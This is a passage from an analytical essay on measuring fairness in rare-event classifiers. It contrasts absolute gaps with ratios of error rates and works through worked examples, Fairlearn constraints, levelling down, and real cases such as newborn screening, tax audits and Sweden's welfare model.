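Yeh and colleagues used two datasets to see which combinations occur in practice. In the COMPAS data on reoffending, they compared African-American with Caucasian defendants. In LIAR, a set of political statements labelled as lies or not, they compared Democratic with Republican speakers. For each dataset, they generated 1.5 million logistic regressions, simple classifiers that add up weighted features, with random weights between −10 and 10. They measured both gaps for the false positive rate, the false negative rate and overall accuracy.

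For accuracy, the absolute and relative gaps fell almost on a straight line. The theorem about intervals explains why, since models without access to the group attribute all had accuracies between 0.3 and 0.7, well away from zero. False positive and false negative rates ranged from 0 to 1, and for these rates the same absolute gap corresponded to very different relative gaps.

Removing race or party from the inputs, along with features that closely track them, made the random models' absolute gaps much smaller, but their relative gaps still ranged from 0 to 1. A model that sees a person's group can flag everyone in one group and nobody in the other, which gives an absolute gap of 1. Yeh and colleagues conclude that many models may satisfy a limit on the absolute gap without anyone having tried to make them fair. However, random weights show which gaps are possible and provide little evidence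 about how often a model trained to predict well would have them.

Neither label is very rare, either. Some of the random models flag almost everyone and others almost nobody. At a prevalence of 1%, their accuracies would be about 0.01 and 0.99, respectively, far outside the range of 0.3 to 0.7. The experiments therefore don't test the rare-label case directly, although the algebra applies to it.

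In the next experiment, Yeh and colleagues trained models to be both accurate and fair by adding a penalty to the usual training objective. The penalty was based on the absolute gap in one set of models and the relative gap in the other. They tried a hundred weights for the penalty, each with a hundred random starting points. The two sets of models ended up along nearly the same line. Some similarity is to be expected, because the relative penalty is the absolute penalty divided by the larger error rate. Switching between them therefore works much like changing the weight, and the experiment already covered a wide range of weights.

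The two approaches gave different results when Yeh and colleagues replaced the penalty with a firm limit. They used the Seldonian Toolkit, software that aims to guarantee, with high confidence, that a trained model stays within a chosen limit. They set limits of 0.025, 0.05, 0.075, 0.1, 0.15 and 0.2 on each measure and ran the algorithm 1,000 times for each. The differences were clearest on COMPAS, where models with a limit on the absolute gap in false negative rate had a wide range of relative gaps, while those with a limit on the relative gap stayed on a straight line.

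For false positive rates on COMPAS, the models with a limit on the absolute gap lay close to one line, and those with a limit on the relative gap lay on two lower lines. Yeh and colleagues take this as further evidence that limiting the relative gap also forces the absolute gap down. But on a lower line, the same absolute gap goes with a smaller relative gap, which by their formula can happen only if the larger false positive rate is higher. So some of the reduction in the relative gap may have come with more false positives.

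They recommend the ratio unless there is an application-specific reason to prefer the difference, such as a law that defines fairness as a difference between rates. They add that researchers who use differences should report both. The theorems support reporting both more strongly than preferring the ratio in general, since the ratio has its own problems when the rates are tiny.

### A choice made by precedent

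The gap is popular even though it can hide large relative disparities. Yeh and colleagues asked five research teams that had used one of the two measures in training why they chose it. All five had chosen the difference because earlier papers had used it, and none cited a theoretical or practical advantage. Five teams are a small sample, but all had published in 2021 or 2022 at FAccT, a leading conference on algorithmic fairness.

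*A survey on measuring indirect discrimination in machine learning* (2015) recommended differences over ratios because ratios react strongly when groups or outcomes are unbalanced, and readers can easily misinterpret them. But the same sensitivity lets a ratio reveal a fivefold disparity between two tiny rates.

*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) still reports the equalized odds difference for every domain it studies, and a ratio only where one is available. That ratio compares the share of people selected in each group, so it wouldn't reveal a fivefold difference in false positive rates if differences in sensitivity or prevalence offset it.

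### From error rates to people

A ratio of 5 between two very small rates may still sound like a technicality. Its practical importance depends on how many people the rates apply to, and for a rare disease nearly everyone is healthy. In the worked example, with 100,000 people in each group, the rates lead to these counts:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 0.1% | 0.5% |
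| Cases found | 90 | 90 |
| False alarms | 100 | 500 |
| False alarms per case found | 1.1 | 5.6 |
| Positive predictive value | 47% | 15% |

A flag in group A is right almost half the time. In group B it is right less than one time in six.

Rearranging Chouldechova's identity, with $p$ again for prevalence, gives the number of false alarms per case found:

$$\frac{1-p}{p} \times \frac{\text{false positive rate}}{\text{sensitivity}}.$$

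At a prevalence of 0.1% and a sensitivity of 90%, the number of false alarms per case found is 1,110 times the false positive rate. A gap of 0.4 percentage points therefore means about 4.4 extra false alarms for every case found. If half of each group had the disease and the error rates stayed the same, the gap would still be 0.4 points, but the multiplier would be only 1.1. More than 99% of flags would then be correct in both groups, and few people would worry about the difference.

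Newborn screening produces figures much like group B's. *Expanded Newborn Screening in Italy* reports false positives for 0.35% of all newborns screened for inherited metabolic disorders in Lombardy. Yet about 85% of the babies referred to clinics (1,208 of 1,414) had none of the disorders. The laboratory had set its cutoffs to favour sensitivity, so it expected many false alarms.

England's screening for cystic fibrosis first measures a protein in a baby's blood and sends samples above a national cutoff for further tests. Laboratories set the cutoff so that about 0.5% of all babies exceed it. Greenfield, Tetlow and colleagues (2026) found in *The Variation in IRT in Different Ethnic Groups in England* that the level exceeded by 0.5% of babies in a group was higher for Black African babies than for White British babies, by 32% on one type of analyser and 38% on the other. A single cutoff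 therefore flags a larger share of healthy Black African babies than of healthy White British babies.

Greenfield and colleagues then looked at ten years of outcomes from five laboratories. Leaving out inconclusive diagnoses, 62% of White British babies with a raised level had cystic fibrosis, compared with 19% of Indian babies and 13% of Black African babies. That is about 0.6, 4.3 and 6.5 false alarms per confirmed case, respectively. The last two figures rest on four and two confirmed cases. Cystic fibrosis is also much rarer among Black African babies, which would lower the predictive value even if the false positive rates were equal. They considered separate cutoffs but judged them impractical, partly because families report ethnicity themselves. They suggest telling clinicians about the difference so they can counsel parents accordingly.

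### Biopsies, investigations and arrests

The harm from a false alarm depends on what follows it. A predictive value of 15% isn't unusual for a first screening test. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, a study in Germany, found that 17.9% of the women recalled after a reading with AI had cancer, against 14.9% without it. Recall leads to further examination, and only some of the women recalled have a biopsy. If every flag in the worked example led straight to a biopsy, 100 healthy people in group A and 500 in group B would have one. A doctor who had learned from group A how far to trust a flag would also overestimate the risk for flagged patients in group B.

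*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) studied about 148 million American tax returns and 780,000 audits. The IRS audited only 0.54% of taxpayers overall. Because the IRS doesn't record race, the study estimated it from names and addresses. It found that Black taxpayers were audited at an estimated 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate for everyone else, a gap of 0.81 to 1.34 percentage points. An audit can do harm even if it clears the taxpayer, because the IRS typically freezes low-income taxpayers' refunds until the audit ends.

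These audit rates include audits that uncovered real errors. But differences in underreported tax don't explain the disparity among people who claim the main tax credit for low earners, because Black claimants faced higher audit rates than other claimants at every level of underreporting.

A higher false positive rate doesn't always mean a lower predictive value. Sweden's social insurance agency used a model to choose which parents to investigate for mistakes or fraud in claims for time off with a sick child. Lighthouse Reports' *How we investigated Sweden’s Suspicion Machine* analyses data from 2017, when the model selected 5,082 of roughly 977,730 applicants. About a fifth of applications contained mistakes, but the model flagged so few applicants that the overall false positive rate would have been only about 0.65% even if every flag had been wrong.

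Women without mistakes were more than 1.7 times as likely to be wrongly flagged as men without mistakes. Because the overall rate was so low, the gap was at most about a third of a percentage point. The ratio was 2.4 for people with a foreign background compared with those with a Swedish one, and more than 3 for people without a university degree compared with graduates. But predictive values differed by a factor of only 1.08 to 1.20, and flags were slightly more often right for people with a foreign background and for those without a degree. The model also caught a larger share of the real mistakes in those groups, which offset the extra false alarms. Groups A and B have equal sensitivity and equal prevalence, so they have no such offset.

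The agency argued that being selected was no disadvantage, because a human investigator always made the final decision. But Lighthouse Reports (2024) describes parents left without money for essentials. Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model* reports that the agency stopped using the model in 2025, during an inspection by the data protection authority.

The stakes are even higher when a flagged person is arrested or detained. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that equal false negative rates may matter most for a test that only triggers a second look, but that due process calls for equal false positive rates in detention decisions, where a false positive means holding someone who would not have offended. If police arrested everyone the model in the worked example flagged, an innocent person's chance of arrest would be about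 1 in 1,000 in group A and 1 in 200 in group B. In group B, police would arrest five or six innocent people for every guilty one.

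## What does a bound on the gap do as a training constraint or a pass mark?

An auditor can use a bound on the gap as a pass mark for a finished model, and a developer can train for the most accurate model that stays within the bound. When the event is rare, a bound on the false positive gap often changes nothing in either case. A bound on the sensitivity gap does have an effect, but training can satisfy it by producing a model that finds fewer cases in the better-served group.

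### Why the bound stops binding

Write $\tau$ for the tolerance. The constraint is

$$\left| \text{FPR}_A - \text{FPR}_B \right| \le \tau,$$

which means that neither group's false positive rate may exceed the other's by more than $\tau$. Because the gap can never exceed the larger rate, the constraint holds automatically when both rates are at most $\tau$, even if one of them is zero.

A constraint binds if removing it would change which model the software chooses. If every usable model has false positive rates below $\tau$ in both groups, the constraint rules none of them out. In the disease screening example, the rates were 0.1% in group A and 0.5% in group B. With $\tau = 0.05$, the model would still pass if group B's rate rose to 5%, which would mean about 5,000 false alarms in group B and 100 in group A.

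Chouldechova's identity shows how rare the event has to be. If at least a share PPV of the flags in each group must be right, no false positive rate can exceed $\tau$ as long as

$$\frac{p}{1-p} \le \tau \times \frac{\text{PPV}}{1-\text{PPV}},$$

where $p$ is the prevalence. The table gives the highest prevalence that satisfies this. If every group's prevalence is below the figure shown, the constraint cannot bind.

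| Tolerance | At least 50% of flags right | At least 20% right | At least 5% right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99% | 0.25% | 0.05% |
| 0.02 | 2.0% | 0.50% | 0.11% |
| 0.05 | 4.8% | 1.2% | 0.26% |
| 0.10 | 9.1% | 2.4% | 0.52% |

### Tolerances in use

The tolerances in the table are typical. Bell and colleagues write that a difference of 2%, 5% or even 10% in false positive rates may be satisfactory, depending on the context. Holistic AI's *Binary Classification*, part of the documentation for a bias-testing toolkit, gives a "fair area" of −0.1 to 0.1 for both the sensitivity gap and the average odds difference, which is the signed average of the gaps in sensitivity and false positive rate. When the label is rare, the false positive gap adds almost nothing to that average, so the result is about half the sensitivity gap. A model with sensitivities of 90% for one group and 71% for the other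 would pass on average odds difference, at about 0.095, but fail on the sensitivity gap, at 0.19.

Fairlearn's default is stricter, at 0.01. But Fairlearn's *Reductions* explains that the limit applies to the difference between each group's rate and the overall rate, so two groups can differ by up to 0.02. The training algorithm, exponentiated gradient, also needs some leeway. Fairlearn guarantees only that the violation is at most twice the sum of any remaining optimisation error and a setting that defaults to 0.01. Even a limit of 0.01 cannot bind at a prevalence of 0.1% if at least 20% of the flags in each group are correct.

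The Colorado Division of Insurance's 2023 *Draft Proposed New Regulation 10-2-xx* included a similar limit for life insurers testing their approval decisions for racial disparities. An insurer with a statistically significant difference in approval rates would need no further testing if the difference was under five percentage points. Suppose an insurer refused 1% of White applicants and 5% of comparable Black applicants. It would pass with a gap of 4 points, despite refusing Black applicants five times as often. For premiums, the same draft used a relative limit of 5% above the average rate. The division had not yet adopted testing rules, according to its *Revised Bulletin No. B-10.004*, which guides insurers on reports due in December 2024.

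The 2022 settlement between Meta and the US Department of Justice over housing advertisements also limits a difference between shares. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes the calculation. Meta compares each group's share of an ad's views with its share of views among the eligible audience, adds up the absolute differences and halves the total. The result must be below 10% or 5% for a set proportion of ads. If a group accounted for 4% of the eligible audience's views and never saw the ad, the result would be 4%, which is below both limits. The arithmetic is the same as for a rare event, though here the group is rare.

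### A summary that depends only on sensitivity

The equalized odds difference is the larger of the sensitivity gap and the false positive rate gap, and for a rare label that is nearly always the sensitivity gap. Suppose a model finds 90 of 100 cases in one group and 85 of 100 in the other. The equalized odds difference is 0.05 whether the two groups' false positive rates are equal or are 0.1% and 0.4%.

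With 100 cases in each group, one extra missed case changes sensitivity by one percentage point. That is more than twice the largest possible false positive gap at a prevalence of 0.1% when at least 20% of flags must be correct. The false positive gap therefore affects the summary only if the two sensitivities are almost identical, as they were in the worked example. A large summary value is no more informative about false positives. Most auditors would investigate a result of 0.2, which would reflect a difference in missed cases.

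Fairlearn's equalized odds ratio is more revealing than the difference. It is calculated by dividing the lowest group rate by the highest, separately for sensitivity and false positives, and taking the smaller result. If the sensitivity ratio is 0.94 and the false positive rates are 0.1% and 0.4%, the equalized odds ratio is 0.25, which is the false positive ratio.

### Meeting the bound by finding fewer cases

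A limit on the sensitivity gap can still bind, but its effect depends on how the software meets it. In the earlier bell-curve model with a threshold of 3.5, two groups of 100,000 people with 100 cases each have a sensitivity gap of 15 percentage points, far outside a tolerance of 5 points (0.05). If the developer can set a separate threshold for each group, they can close the gap in two simple ways. The table rounds the counts to whole people.

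| Thresholds | Cases found in A and B | False alarms in A and B | Total errors | Equalized odds difference | False positive rate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 for both | 31 and 16 | 23 and 69 | 245 | 0.15 | 3 |
| Lower B's to 3 | 31 and 31 | 23 and 346 | 507 | 0.003 | 15 |
| Raise A's to 4 | 16 and 16 | 3 and 69 | 240 | 0.0007 | 22 |

Lowering group B's threshold finds 15 more ill people but causes 277 more false positives. Raising group A's threshold misses 15 more ill people but causes 20 fewer false positives, so total errors fall slightly. Software that minimises errors would therefore raise group A's threshold. Either change brings the equalized odds difference close to zero but makes the relative disparity in false positives much worse.

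In this example, giving more weight to missed cases makes lowering B's threshold the better choice only if a missed case counts as much as about ten false alarms. One example in Fairlearn uses a weight of nine, which would still favour raising A's threshold.

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call this levelling down, which means closing a gap by making a better-off group worse off without helping anyone else. They imagine a system that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases among Black patients. Developers can first change some uncertain "low risk" predictions for Black patients to "high risk". Once further such changes would reduce accuracy too much, developers can still shrink the gap by changing some white patients' predictions from high risk to low. Those white patients lose follow-up care without any Black patient gaining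 it.

Mittelstadt and colleagues say levelling down happens because a parity measure requires two rates to match but doesn't specify the level at which they should match. Developers usually choose the level that gives the highest accuracy, and changing the least certain predictions reduces accuracy the least. Levelling down reduces accuracy even less when the label is rare. In the bell-curve example, fewer than a third of the people in group A who score close to 3.5 are ill, so removing their flags prevents more errors than it causes.

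To see how often this happens, Mittelstadt and colleagues ran Fairlearn's introductory example, which uses census income data. They imposed demographic parity, equal true negative rates and equal sensitivity in turn. Each time, the equalized rate rose for the worse-off group and fell for the better-off one. A method from AIF360 had the same effect. They concede that these results alone don't show whether the losses were necessary. They also cite work in computer vision by Zietlow and colleagues, in which most fairness methods reduced average sensitivity for every group, not only the better-off one.

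The pattern is different for tabular data. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested eight methods on 44 prediction tasks and found that they mostly helped disadvantaged groups at the expense of privileged ones. Depending on the method, sensitivity rose substantially for disadvantaged groups in 22% to 88% of tasks and fell substantially for privileged groups in 25% to 63%. Applying the best method only to disadvantaged groups preserved the privileged groups' results and raised the share of people selected by 0.01 on average, compared with applying it to everyone. That is a small increase for outcomes such as high income or good credit, but for a disease with a prevalence of 0.1%, it would mean ten extra flags for every true case.

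Levelling down can also happen outside prediction. Imana and colleagues found that Meta's settlement allows the company to reduce disparities by showing housing ads to fewer people. They ran pairs of identical ads, one with Meta's correction system and one without. The corrected ads had smaller disparities but reached fewer people for the same money. Splitting the budget between groups reached more people in every group than Meta's system did, so the loss was avoidable.

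One safeguard is a no-harm rule. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) requires that no group face a higher risk of error than it did under the original model. For a rare label, whether the rule protects people depends on the measure of risk. If risk means the share of people misclassified, the rule allows raising group A's threshold in the table, because errors in group A fall from 92 to 87. The rule would need a separate requirement on sensitivity to protect the 15 people whose illness the model now misses.

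Mittelstadt and colleagues propose requiring a minimum rate for every group instead of bounding the gap. For example, a developer might require a sensitivity of at least 80% in each group, and couldn't meet that requirement by making predictions worse for the better-off group. In their experiments on the income data, minimum rates closed gaps without levelling down, though usually with lower accuracy than a parity constraint for the same gap. They show results for the share of people selected and the true negative rate. They found similar behaviour for sensitivity, but too few distinct models to plot clearly, because fewer than a quarter of people had the positive label. That is still a far higher share than for a rare disease.

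### The impossibility theorem with some slack

Even without levelling down, some gaps have to remain, because a classifier cannot have both equal predictive value and equal error rates across groups unless the groups' prevalences are equal or it predicts perfectly (the impossibility theorem). By Chouldechova's identity, if two groups have the same predictive value and sensitivity, the ratio of their false positive rates must equal the ratio of their odds of the event.

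Bell and colleagues argue that this is less restrictive than it sounds, because practitioners rarely need exact equality. They allow each measure to differ by up to a tolerance and ask which combinations of rates become possible. They call these combinations the fairness region.

When the three measures are the false positive rate, the false negative rate and accuracy, the region has a simple formula. Plot one group's false positive rate against its false negative rate in a square with sides of length 1. If $\delta$ is the difference in prevalence between the groups, the share of the square that is feasible is

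$$\frac{4\tau}{\delta} - \frac{4\tau^2}{\delta^2}.$$

With a tolerance of 0.05, three quarters of the square is feasible when the prevalences differ by 20 points, and the whole square is feasible when they differ by 10 points, or $2\tau$. The formula doesn't apply to smaller differences, which include every comparison between two rare events at this tolerance. For example, if the prevalences are 0.2% and 0.1%, a model with identical error rates in both groups has accuracies that differ by at most 0.1 points, so the constraint on accuracy rules out nothing.

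Bell and colleagues found no such formula when they used predictive value instead of accuracy, so they counted feasible combinations on a grid with steps of one percentage point. Raising the tolerance from 0 to 0.1 increased the count from 3,640 to 199,314. The count was highest when both prevalences were near 50% and lower for uncommon events. That decline is weak evidence about very rare events, because the grid's lowest prevalence is 1% and it has no false positive rates between 0 and 1%.

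They also tested the idea on five datasets covering Ukrainian school exams, Portuguese students, Taiwanese loans, diabetes in Bangladesh and American census data. For each outcome and pair or set of groups, they looked for a selection of $k$ people that met all three fairness limits without lowering the required predictive value. They found one for at least one value of $k$ in 29 of 32 combinations. These included travel times in New York, where prevalence differed by almost 21 points between racial groups but was fairly close to 50%. The search failed for a German exam, where prevalence was 27% in rural areas and 8.6% in urban ones. Because the search used the true outcomes, it shows only that a fair selection exists. Bell and colleagues leave open how to train a model that finds it.

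For a rare event, one can satisfy all three limits very easily. Suppose prevalence is 0.2% in one group and 0.1% in the other, and the model has a predictive value of 20% and a sensitivity of 80% in both. The identity gives these results per 100,000 people:

| | Higher-prevalence group | Lower-prevalence group |
|---|---|---|
| True cases | 200 | 100 |
| Cases found | 160 | 80 |
| False alarms | 640 | 320 |
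| False positive rate | 0.64% | 0.32% |

The gaps in predictive value and sensitivity are zero, and the false positive gap is about 0.003. The model passes at a tolerance of 0.05, and would pass at 0.01. Yet healthy people in the first group are twice as likely to get a false alarm as those in the second, as the theorem requires. The conflict remains, but the model passes because the disparity is in false positive rates so small that the difference between them is tiny.

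The conflict is easy to see when it produces a gap in predictive value instead. Suppose the model keeps its sensitivity of 80% but has a false positive rate of 0.32% in both groups. It then satisfies equalized odds exactly, but its predictive value is 33% in the first group and 20% in the second. That 13-point gap exceeds every tolerance Bell and colleagues mention.

They are still right mathematically that many models satisfy all three limits when the tolerance is absolute. That result is also useful for common outcomes, where 5 points is a modest fraction of most error rates. The rarest outcome in their main results table affected 5.3% of students. They also advise choosing the tolerance with people who know the application. For a rare event, though, many models count as "fair" partly because the gap is measured in percentage points. The doubled false positive rate may or may not be unfair,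 since the group with twice the false alarms also has twice as many cases found.

### Ratio constraints in training

A developer who wants to limit relative disparity can constrain the ratio directly. In Fairlearn, one chooses a number $r$ between 0 and 1, and each group's rate must satisfy

$$r \le \frac{\text{group rate}}{\text{overall rate}} \le \frac{1}{r}.$$

With $r = 0.9$, each group's rate must be between 90% and about 111% of the overall rate, so one group's rate can be at most $1/0.9^2$, or about 1.23, times another's. In the worked example, groups A and B have false positive rates of 0.1% and 0.5%, and the overall rate is 0.3%. Group A's rate is a third of the overall rate and group B's is five thirds of it, so the model fails.

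But the software doesn't work with the ratio in this form. To keep the constraints linear, it multiplies out the denominators:

$$r \times \text{group rate} - \text{overall rate} \le s, \qquad r \times \text{overall rate} - \text{group rate} \le s.$$

Here $s$ is an optional slack, which is zero by default in Fairlearn but 0.01 in the documentation's example. For group B, the left side of the first inequality is 0.9 × 0.005 − 0.003 = 0.0015. For group A, the left side of the second is 0.9 × 0.003 − 0.001 = 0.0017. Both are well below 0.01, so the model passes a constraint meant to keep the groups within about 23% of each other. When every rate is below 1%, a slack of 0.01 makes the ratio limit as ineffective as a limit on the gap.

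Setting the slack to zero solves only part of the problem, because the training algorithm's guarantee still allows an absolute violation of 0.02 with default settings, more than ten times the violation in this example. The algorithm may do much better in practice, but a developer has to check the ratio in the finished model.

A ratio constraint that does bind can also have unwelcome effects when rates are near zero. If group A has no false alarms in the training data and group B has a few, the constraint fails for every positive $r$ unless $s$ is above zero. The model can comply by removing every false alarm in group B, which may mean missing many cases, or by adding some in group A. In the worked example, raising the number of false alarms in group A from 100 to 410 would satisfy the limit with $r = 0.9$, with group B still at 500. This would be levelling down again, because it would flag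 310 more healthy people and benefit nobody.

For true cases, Fairlearn's constraint compares sensitivities, not false negative rates. The choice matters when a model finds nearly all true cases. If sensitivity is 98% in one group and 90% in another of the same size, both are within 5% of the overall rate and pass easily at $r = 0.9$, even though the model misses 10% of cases in the second group, five times the 2% it misses in the first.

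## When does the ratio mislead, and the small gap inform?

Multiplying an absolute gap by the number of people exposed to the error gives the number of extra people affected. In the screening example, this is about 400 extra false alarms in group B, which can't be calculated from the rate ratio of 5 alone. Rates of 5 and 1 in a million have the same ratio, but in a group of 100,000 they would most likely mean no extra false alarms.

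The harm from each error also matters. Suppose a bank's fraud model wrongly flags 5 in a million honest payments from one group of customers and 1 in a million from another, and a customer only has to tap a button to confirm. That is four extra taps per million payments, and few people would redesign the model to avoid them. If a medical test that led straight to the removal of an organ had the same two rates, four more healthy people per million would lose one. The ratio and the gap are the same in both cases. Someone still has to judge how bad each error is, but the gap can then be multiplied by that harm and by the number of payments or tests to estimate the total extra harm.

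The multiplication can also show that a tiny gap matters. If the bank handled ten billion payments a year from the first group, a gap of 4 in a million would mean 40,000 extra interruptions a year.

### The same model at different thresholds

Ratios also tend to grow when an outcome becomes rarer, even if nothing else changes. The table adds two lower thresholds to the earlier bell-curve example, in which healthy people's scores are centred on 0 in group A and 0.3 in group B. It compares the groups in four ways, and each ratio is the larger figure divided by the smaller.

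| Threshold | FPR in A | FPR in B | Gap, points | Ratio of shares flagged | Ratio of shares not flagged | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 84.1% | 90.3% | 6.2 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 0 | 50.0% | 61.8% | 11.8 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 15.9% | 24.2% | 8.3 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 4.5% | 2.2 | 2.0 | 1.02 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 0.135% | 0.347% | 0.2 | 2.6 | 1.002 | 2.6 |

Between thresholds 1 and 3, the gap falls from 8.3 points to 0.2 while the ratio of false positive rates rises from 1.5 to 2.6, even though the model gives every person the same score throughout. An auditor might conclude from the ratio alone that the model had become more biased, or from the gap alone that someone had fixed it. Per 100,000 healthy people in each group, the number of extra false alarms in group B falls from about 8,300 to about 210.

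The ratio of false positive rates grows with the threshold because of the shape of the curves. At a score of $x$, healthy people in group B are $e^{0.3x - 0.045}$ times as common as those in group A, which is 1.3 times at a score of 1 and 2.4 times at a score of 3. The ratio is an average of these figures over all scores above the threshold, so it rises as a higher threshold removes the smallest figures.

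James Scanlan, a Washington lawyer who specialises in discrimination statistics, has written about this pattern since 1987. He argues that the rarer an outcome is, the larger the relative difference in experiencing it tends to be, and the smaller the relative difference in avoiding it. In *Approaches to measuring health disparities that are unaffected by the prevalence* (2008), he adds that as an outcome goes from nearly universal to rare, the absolute difference rises and then falls, while the odds ratio falls and then rises. The table shows all these patterns.

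Schield's *Statistical Literacy* gives an example from the public schools of St. Paul, Minnesota. The district narrowed the kinds of behaviour that led to suspension, and teachers took training in racial equity. Suspension rates fell for both Black and white students, but the ratio between them rose from 6.2 to 7.6. When two rates fall, their ratio rises if the lower rate falls by the larger percentage. Scanlan complains that officials expect the ratio to shrink when they make a bad outcome rarer, and then treat its growth as evidence of discrimination.

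The rule has exceptions, but Thomas and Hettmansperger (2017) prove in *Risk ratios and Scanlan's HRX* that it holds whenever the two groups' scores have a monotone likelihood ratio, meaning that one group becomes steadily more common relative to the other as the score rises. Bell curves with equal spread meet this condition, and college admission test scores come close. On the SAT reading test, Black and white students' scores have similar spreads, and their averages differ by about 100 points. In Thomas and Hettmansperger's figures, white students are about 1.5 times as likely as Black students to score above 400 and about five times as likely to score above 600.

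Small departures from the rule's assumptions can break it. If the standard deviation in group A were 1.1 instead of 1, the ratio of B's false positive rate to A's would fall from 1.3 at a threshold of 1 to 1.1 at a threshold of 3. At a threshold of 4, group A would have the higher rate. Thomas and Hettmansperger therefore reject Scanlan's claim that the pattern is practically universal. They particularly object to his applying it to arrest warrants in Ferguson, Missouri, where nobody had shown that officers' decisions resembled a cutoff on a single score. A classifier with a threshold does use such a cutoff, so the rule is more plausible here, but an auditor can check the distribution of scores instead of assuming its shape.

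Scanlan wants a measure that stays the same when a cutoff moves, and has promoted one based on bell curves. It converts each rate into the cutoff's position on a standard bell curve, then subtracts one position from the other. In the table this gives 0.3 in every row, which is the distance between the two groups' scores. Schield objects that real data may not follow bell curves. The measure also doesn't show how the cutoff affects each group's members. At a threshold of 3, a healthy person in group B is 2.6 times as likely as one in group A to get a false alarm, whatever the reason.

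### Which outcome to count

A ratio also depends on whether it compares error rates or success rates. If a model's sensitivity is 99% in one group and 97% in another, the ratio of sensitivities is 0.98, which looks nearly equal. The corresponding false negative rates are 1% and 3%, a ratio of 3, but the absolute gap is 2 percentage points for both measures.

Two ratios computed from the same data can show opposite trends in a disparity. Schield compares infant deaths in the United States in 1983 and 1997. The ratio of Black to white mortality rose from 2.0 to 2.4, so the disparity appeared to grow. The ratio of Black to white survival moved closer to 1, from 0.990 to 0.992, so the disparity appeared to shrink.

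Medical statisticians have argued since at least 1958 over whether to compare the shares of people who suffer an outcome or the shares who escape it. Anders Huitfeldt and colleagues propose using the first comparison when a medical intervention lowers the risk and the second when it raises the risk, as Modrák (2023) describes in *Count the living or the dead?*

The rule doesn't transfer well to groups of people, because an intervention has a natural baseline, doing nothing, but neither group is the natural baseline for the other. If group A of the screening example is the baseline, belonging to group B raises the risk of a false alarm, so we would compare the shares of people without a false alarm, 99.9% and 99.5%, and find almost no disparity. If group B is the baseline, belonging to group A lowers the risk, so we would compare the false alarms themselves and find that they are a fifth as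 common in group A.

The odds ratio avoids the choice between comparing detections and comparing misses. The odds of an outcome are the share who have it divided by the share who don't. With a sensitivity of 99%, the odds of detection are 99 to 1, and with 97% they are about 32 to 1. The odds of detection therefore differ by a factor of about 3.1, and so do the odds of a miss.

This symmetry is useful for sensitivity but doesn't help much with tiny false positive rates. When nearly everyone avoids the outcome, the odds almost equal the rate, so the odds ratio almost equals the rate ratio. For groups A and B in the screening example, the odds ratio is 5.02 and the rate ratio is 5. The odds ratio also grows with the threshold as the rate ratio does, from 1.7 at threshold 1 to 2.6 at threshold 3.

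How an improvement is presented may influence people more than it should. *Biases in Improvement Decisions*, which covers 11 studies with 5,342 adults, found that people behave as if they focus on the relative reduction in bad outcomes. They value the same 10-point improvement differently depending on where it starts. Raising sensitivity from 85% to 95% removes two thirds of the missed cases, while raising it from 45% to 55% removes less than a fifth, but both changes find ten more of every 100 ill people.

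### Dividing the gap by its maximum

Indrė Žliobaitė's *A survey on measuring indirect discrimination in machine learning* advises against ratios, but its preferred measure isn't the plain gap either. It is the normalised difference, the gap divided by the largest gap possible at the same overall rate. For false positives, let $r$ be the share of all healthy people whom the model flags, and $w$ the share of healthy people who belong to the group with the higher rate. The gap is largest when as many of the flags as possible fall on that group, which gives

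$$\text{largest possible gap} = \min\left(\frac{r}{w}, \frac{1-r}{1-w}\right).$$

In the screening example, $r$ is 0.3% and $w$ is one half, so the gap could be at most 0.6 points. The actual gap is 0.4 points, so the normalised difference is 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67, which is a much more alarming number than the raw gap of 0.004.

Žliobaitė tested the measures on artificial datasets of 10,000 points with a known amount of discrimination, averaging the results over 100 runs. Discrimination was the share of people among whom the favoured group had taken all the best scores. The normalised difference recovered the true amount across different group sizes and shares of favourable decisions. The plain difference failed when the data were very unbalanced. With 90% of people in the disadvantaged group and 90% of all decisions favourable, it stayed near zero even when discrimination was almost complete,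 because it cannot exceed 0.11 in that setting. When only 10% of decisions were favourable, ratios could indicate severe discrimination where there was almost none.

So the survey recommends the plain difference only when groups and outcomes are fairly balanced, which excludes rare labels. Its preferred alternative also resembles a ratio more than its name suggests. When the outcome is rare and the groups are equal in size, the normalised difference is

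$$\frac{R-1}{R+1},$$

where $R$ is the rate ratio. It therefore depends only on the ratio, and it rises with the threshold too, from 0.21 to 0.44 between thresholds 1 and 3 in the bell-curve example.

The normalised difference also depends on group sizes when they are unequal. Rates of 0.5% and 0.1% give a normalised difference of 0.29 if the group with the higher rate is a tenth of healthy people, and 0.78 if it is nine tenths. A small minority with five times the false alarm rate of everyone else would thus score lower than a large majority with the same disparity. This may suit someone who wants to know how far the flags are from the most lopsided distribution possible, but it is hard to defend as a measure of what each person in the minority faces.

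Žliobaitė disagrees less than it appears with Yeh and colleagues, who prefer the ratio. They divide the absolute gap by the larger rate, while she divides it by the largest possible gap, and both divisors are small for a rare outcome. One reason they accept for using the difference is that its mathematical form can make a constraint easier to optimise. Needing to count the people harmed seems at least as good a reason.

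### The debate over health inequalities

Researchers who study health inequalities have faced the same choice for longer. *Implicit Value Judgments in the Measurement of Health Inequalities* (Harper, King and colleagues, 2010) compares prostate cancer death rates among Black and white men in the United States from 1990 to 2005. The rates fell by 31% for Black men and 36% for white men. The difference between them shrank from 42.3 to 31.3 deaths per 100,000, but the ratio grew from 2.18 to 2.38. Studies that reported only the ratio concluded that the inequality had worsened.

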